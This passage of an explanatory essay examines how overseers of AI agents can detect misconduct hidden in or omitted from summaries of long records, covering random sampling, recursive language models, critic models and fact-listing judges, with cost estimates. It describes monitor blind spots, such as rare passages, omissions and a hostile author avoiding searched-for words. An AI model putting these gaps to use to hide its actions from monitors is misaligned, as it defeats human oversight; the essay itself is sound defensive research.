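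Some passages look innocent on their own, however carefully someone reads them. In the earlier example, a March chunk lists the firms a company paid and an October chunk lists firms owned by managers' relatives. A sample of 20 chunks includes exactly one of these 18% of the time, in which case the overseer sees an ordinary list of names. It includes both only 1% of the time. Sampling is much more likely to reveal the wife's resentment, which shows in forty small signs. A sample contains four of these on average, and someone who reads the sampled chunks together might notice the pattern.

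The length of the record matters only if the hidden content is rare. If 5% of all chunks show misconduct, a sample of 60 chunks has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, whether the record is one novel or ten thousand. But if ten thousand novels contain a single incriminating passage, a sample of the same size has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including it.

### Putting new questions to the source

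Often the overseer has a question that nobody had thought of when the summarizer ran. A researcher on OpenAI's book project later gave an example of what a better system would do. Suppose the second chapter includes a character whom the summary of the first doesn't mention. The system should ask a model that has read the first chapter who the character is. The unfamiliar name reveals the gap. The ledger's summary has no such clue to the missing payment, so the auditor has to think of the question without help.

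*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about texts of almost any length. A program stores the text outside the main model's context, where code can search and split it. The main model starts with only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code that searches for passages and sends them, each with a question, to another model. The program stores the answers and shows the main model only a short extract of any long output, so its context doesn't fill up. The main model can repeat these steps until it is ready to answer.

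An auditor could use such a system to find the payment to the relative's firm. The code would ask a model to list the firms in each chunk that the company paid and those that relatives own, then look for exact matches between the two lists. Neither entry would have to look important, but the auditor would have to know that dealings with relatives were worth checking.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with an agent that repeatedly summarized what it had read, and with GPT-5 reading the text directly. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in parentheses.

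| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarizing agent | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine facts from several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 (text too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Answer questions about software code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Classify and tally nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
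| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The largest difference is on pairs, the task most like matching the March and October lists. When Zhang and colleagues let the secondary models divide up their own tasks, the score on pairs rose to 76. But the summarizing agent's score of 0.1 is weak evidence about summaries. The texts were far shorter than GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so the agent may never have needed to summarize. GPT-5 alone did just as badly, so relating many pairs of distant items is evidently hard for a model even when it has the whole text.

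The document search is a better test of what summaries lose, since its texts were at least 20 times longer than the window. The summarizing agent may have been handicapped because a small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote its summaries. But Salle and colleagues report that Zhang's team found GPT-5's own summaries did about equally well on that task.

The recursive model may not read everything. In the document search, it often used its prior knowledge to narrow down where to look. It cost $0.99 on average, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once, so it probably left much of the text unread. Searching this way is efficient if the author wrote plainly, but a hostile author could avoid the words an auditor would search for. The auditor would then have to pay for a model to examine every chunk.

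The system was also slow because it ran its questions one after another, and a few runs became expensive when the model struggled to find an answer. The open model Qwen3-Coder sent out thousands of questions for basic tasks until the researchers warned it not to.

### Access to the original is not enough

Zhang and colleagues also gave texts to two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, as files they could open and search. The agents scored 84 and 94 on the document search but only 6.5 and 4.8 on pairs, even though every entry was available to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such agents lack a way to run a model inside a loop, which would let code put the same question to every part of a text.

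Salle and colleagues tested whether access to the original would help agents that summarize their own work. Before each compaction, a program saved the agent's full history to a file, and the summary included the file's location, so in principle nothing was lost. Yet the agents did no better than with ordinary summaries on any of three sets of tasks. On one set, which involved reproducing machine learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's average score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That drop may be due to chance, since the team used only three papers and ran each twice.

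The tasks left little room for the saved history to help, because the goal never changed and the agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading the files that contained their work. Salle and colleagues did not report how often the agents opened the saved history.

An agent might not use such a file even when it would help. If the summary has dropped a rule, such as a ban on internet access, the agent won't notice, so it has no reason to look for the rule. An agent that read back the whole history would also have to summarize again immediately, because compaction started at 160,000 tokens in this experiment. It could search the file instead, but it would need to know what to search for.

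Overseers face the same difficulty. OpenAI's investigating agent can read an agent's full history, but it starts only after another reviewer has flagged something. Overseers can avoid relying on suspicion by reading random samples of the original text or by following fixed routines, such as rereading a user's first message whenever an agent has compacted its history.

### Reading everything

One pass by a small model is cheap. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5-mini works out to about 25 cents per million tokens. METR's transcripts are as long as 10,000 novels, or roughly 1.2 billion tokens. At that price, reading that much text would cost about $300.

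In practice, full reading may take more than one pass through the text. Each new question may need another pass, and a monitor that follows an agent in real time may have to read the same material repeatedly. If it rereads the whole history after each of 1,000 steps of similar length, it processes about 500 times as much text as the finished history contains. Even with a context window of a million tokens, a program would have to split a record of 1.2 billion tokens into at least 1,200 parts and combine the results, which brings back the problem of facts that matter only together.

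Even when a text fits in the context window, how well a model reads it depends on the question. Leading models can reliably find one unusual phrase among more than a million tokens, but GPT-5 scored only 44 on a text of 131,000 tokens when the answer depended on nearly every line. Newer models handle long inputs better, but in 2026 tests, leading models used as monitors still missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

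Summaries can help a monitor even when it could read the original. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, found that AI monitors detected an average of 77% of cases where an agent carried out harmful tasks on a computer. Two-level summaries like Anthropic's improved detection by up to 13%, with the newer of the two monitoring models gaining more. The agents were limited to 15 steps by default, so the records were short, and the summaries probably helped by bringing scattered actions together.

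This result provides little evidence about long records or hidden passages. The comparison covered one agent and 52 tasks, so even the largest improvement was at most about seven extra detections. Tian and colleagues also didn't report false alarms, so detection may have risen only because summaries made the monitors more likely to flag anything.

### Critics that look for omissions

An overseer can avoid reading the original by having a model compare it with the summary and report what is missing. OpenAI tried an early version of this soon after the book project. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Most of the models' criticisms were about missing content.

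In one test, labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms written by a model. They took about as long either way, and the summary's author considered a similar share of their criticisms valid, 71% with help and 73% without.

The passages in this test were only 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long, and the deception was in the summary, whereas a hostile author would put it in the source. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognize a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. An overseer could still treat a model's judgment that a summary is bad as a reason to open the original.

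Later work showed that models are much worse at noticing missing text than added text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The best of 14 models had an average F1 score of 71%, although the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, three of the models found them with F1 scores of at least 86%. Removing fewer lines made the task harder, so an overseer would probably find a single omission especially hard to detect.

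Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to others. A gap contains no token to attend to. Marking each place where a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, but an overseer can't do the same, because placing the marker requires knowing what is missing. Letting models reason at length raised scores by only 7.9%, and the reasoning was nearly three times as long as the document.

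A simple program that compares files line by line would find every missing line in this test, but it would be useless on a real summary, which rewords everything it keeps.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in models that review lists of acceptable answers. The models detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. The paper also argues that checking part of a set can't prove that nothing is missing from it. Likewise, an overseer who checks 150 of a record's 200 chunks and finds no omissions has not ruled them out in the other 50.

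### Listing the facts first

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a way to make the search for omissions easier. They made 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. In 298 pairs, the second note lacked a fact from the first, and in the rest it contained an added or altered statement. A judge model read each note along with the consultation transcript.

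Across eight versions, the judge scored the flawed note below its intact counterpart 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the flaw was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. The two versions that flagged notes most often flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the intact ones. Rewording the instructions and combining eight verdicts did not make the judge usable.

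The judge did better when it had specific facts to look up in the note. In one method, one model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checked whether each fact was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes, with false alarms on 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs such judges commercially, but the results don't flatter them, since the best method still missed almost two thirds of the incomplete notes.

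Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its usual place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. This failure matters less because a reader could still find the fact.

Lists of facts are harder to use with a summary tree. A medical note should contain most of the important facts from a consultation, and Fox and colleagues' system listed about 39 of them. If each of a book's 200 chunks had as many, the list would contain 7,800 facts, and a summary 300 times shorter than the book would rightly omit nearly all of them. The checker would have to decide which omissions matter, and might dismiss the same facts the summarizer did.

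Written criteria can make those decisions more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts without criteria, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that followed a written guide reached 0.66. An overseer could write such a guide for the kinds of misconduct they foresee, for example by grading any dealing with a manager's relative as critical.

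### What each check costs

The table compares the checks for a record as long as an average book in OpenAI's project, or 200 chunks of 600 tokens each. A person working at the labelers' pace reads about 10,000 tokens an hour. The costs for models are based on a price of 25 cents per million tokens and cover only one reading of the original.

| Check | Original text read | Cost | What it can miss |
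|---|---|---|---|
| Follow five citations | 3,000 tokens | 18 minutes of a person's time | Anything the summary omits |
| Read 20 random chunks | 12,000 tokens | 72 minutes of a person's time | Rare passages and links between chunks |
| Have a model put one question to every chunk | 120,000 tokens | About 3 cents | Anything the question doesn't cover |
| Have a model list the facts and check the summary | 120,000 tokens | About 3 cents, plus the checks | Facts the model doesn't list or ranks too low |
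| Have a person read everything | 120,000 tokens | 12 hours of a person's time | Anything the reader doesn't recognize |

A person's time is by far the most expensive item, so it makes sense to have models check every chunk against a standard set of questions, even if the summary looks innocent, and to save people's time for what models do badly. Twenty questions would cost about 60 cents per record, or more with stronger models. Because someone still has to check the warnings, the false-alarm rate may limit the number of questions more than the price does.

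An overseer with ten hours a week could read about 167 chunks. Reading all of them from one suspicious record would give an 83% chance of finding a single hidden passage. Spreading them across many records with innocent-looking summaries would test whether those summaries can be trusted. If none of the 167 chunks showed misconduct, the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the chunks in those records contained misconduct that a reader of the chunk would recognize. If the records had a million chunks between them, there could still be almost 20,000 such chunks.
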